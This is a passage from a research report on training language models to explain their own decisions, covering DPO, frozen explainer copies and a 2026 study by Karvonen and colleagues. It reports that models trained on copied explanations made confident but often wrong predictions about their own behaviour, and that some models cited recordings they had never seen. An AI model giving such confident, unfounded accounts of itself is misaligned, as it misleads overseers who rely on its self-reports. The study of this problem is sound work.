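| Study | Model whose behaviour supplies the labels | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Daumé | Fine-tuned review classifier | No, a copy learns to explain |
| Admoni and colleagues | Original Llama model | Only if the trained model also gives the answers |
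| SAEExplainer | Model that contains the features | No |
| RewardExplainer | Reward model | No |
| Cheah and colleagues | Model in training | Yes |

Developers can freeze the model that makes the decisions and train a copy to explain them. With LoRA, they can use a single model, turning the added matrices off for decisions and on for explanations. Keeping the decision model frozen may limit the improvement. On ECQA, DPO raised Llama 3.2 3B's average correlation under LIME by 9.7 per cent when the trained model also gave the answers, but by only 0.6 per cent when the original model gave them. If the trained model also has to make the decisions, iterative DPO with new labels each round would keep the preference pairs closer to its current behaviour.

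### Trained explanations that misled strong predictors

A separate explainer still needs examples that describe the model's real reasons. In an August 2026 study, Karvonen and colleagues tried to obtain such examples by experiment. An investigating model looked for unexpected behaviour in another model's replies, edited the prompt in several ways, measured how often the behaviour still occurred, and wrote an explanation of its cause. One run produced 28,330 investigations and cost about $26,000.

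As described earlier, models trained on these explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The trained models confidently predicted that specific edits would change their behaviour, but these predictions were often wrong. On the simpler task of identifying whether a hint had determined the answer, the larger trained model's accuracy rose from 59 to 68 per cent, while the smaller model's did not improve.

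This is not direct evidence against DPO, because Karvonen and colleagues probably used supervised fine-tuning. They describe the explanations as training targets and cite neither DPO nor GRPO. They also warn that many of the explanations are likely to be partly wrong. Even a correct explanation may be a poor example to copy, because the investigator ran experiments before writing it and the trained model has not. Copying such explanations can teach a model to sound as confident as an investigator without having the evidence, much as the Hindi fact-checks may have taught models to cite recordings they had never seen.

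Training on the measured outcomes worked much better. After the researchers trained the models to predict, yes or no, whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, accuracy rose substantially, including on conversations from a different source. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. They apparently had no special access to their own workings, since a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well.

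The measured outcomes could also supply preference pairs. A developer could sample several explanations of one behaviour, have a predictor use each to forecast the effects of the edits, and mark the explanation that led to the best forecasts as chosen. An explanation with a confident but false claim would become a rejected output, whereas SFT on finished explanations includes no examples of such mistakes to avoid. The predictor would have to be strong, since pairs labelled by a weak predictor could reward the same explanations that misled the strong ones.
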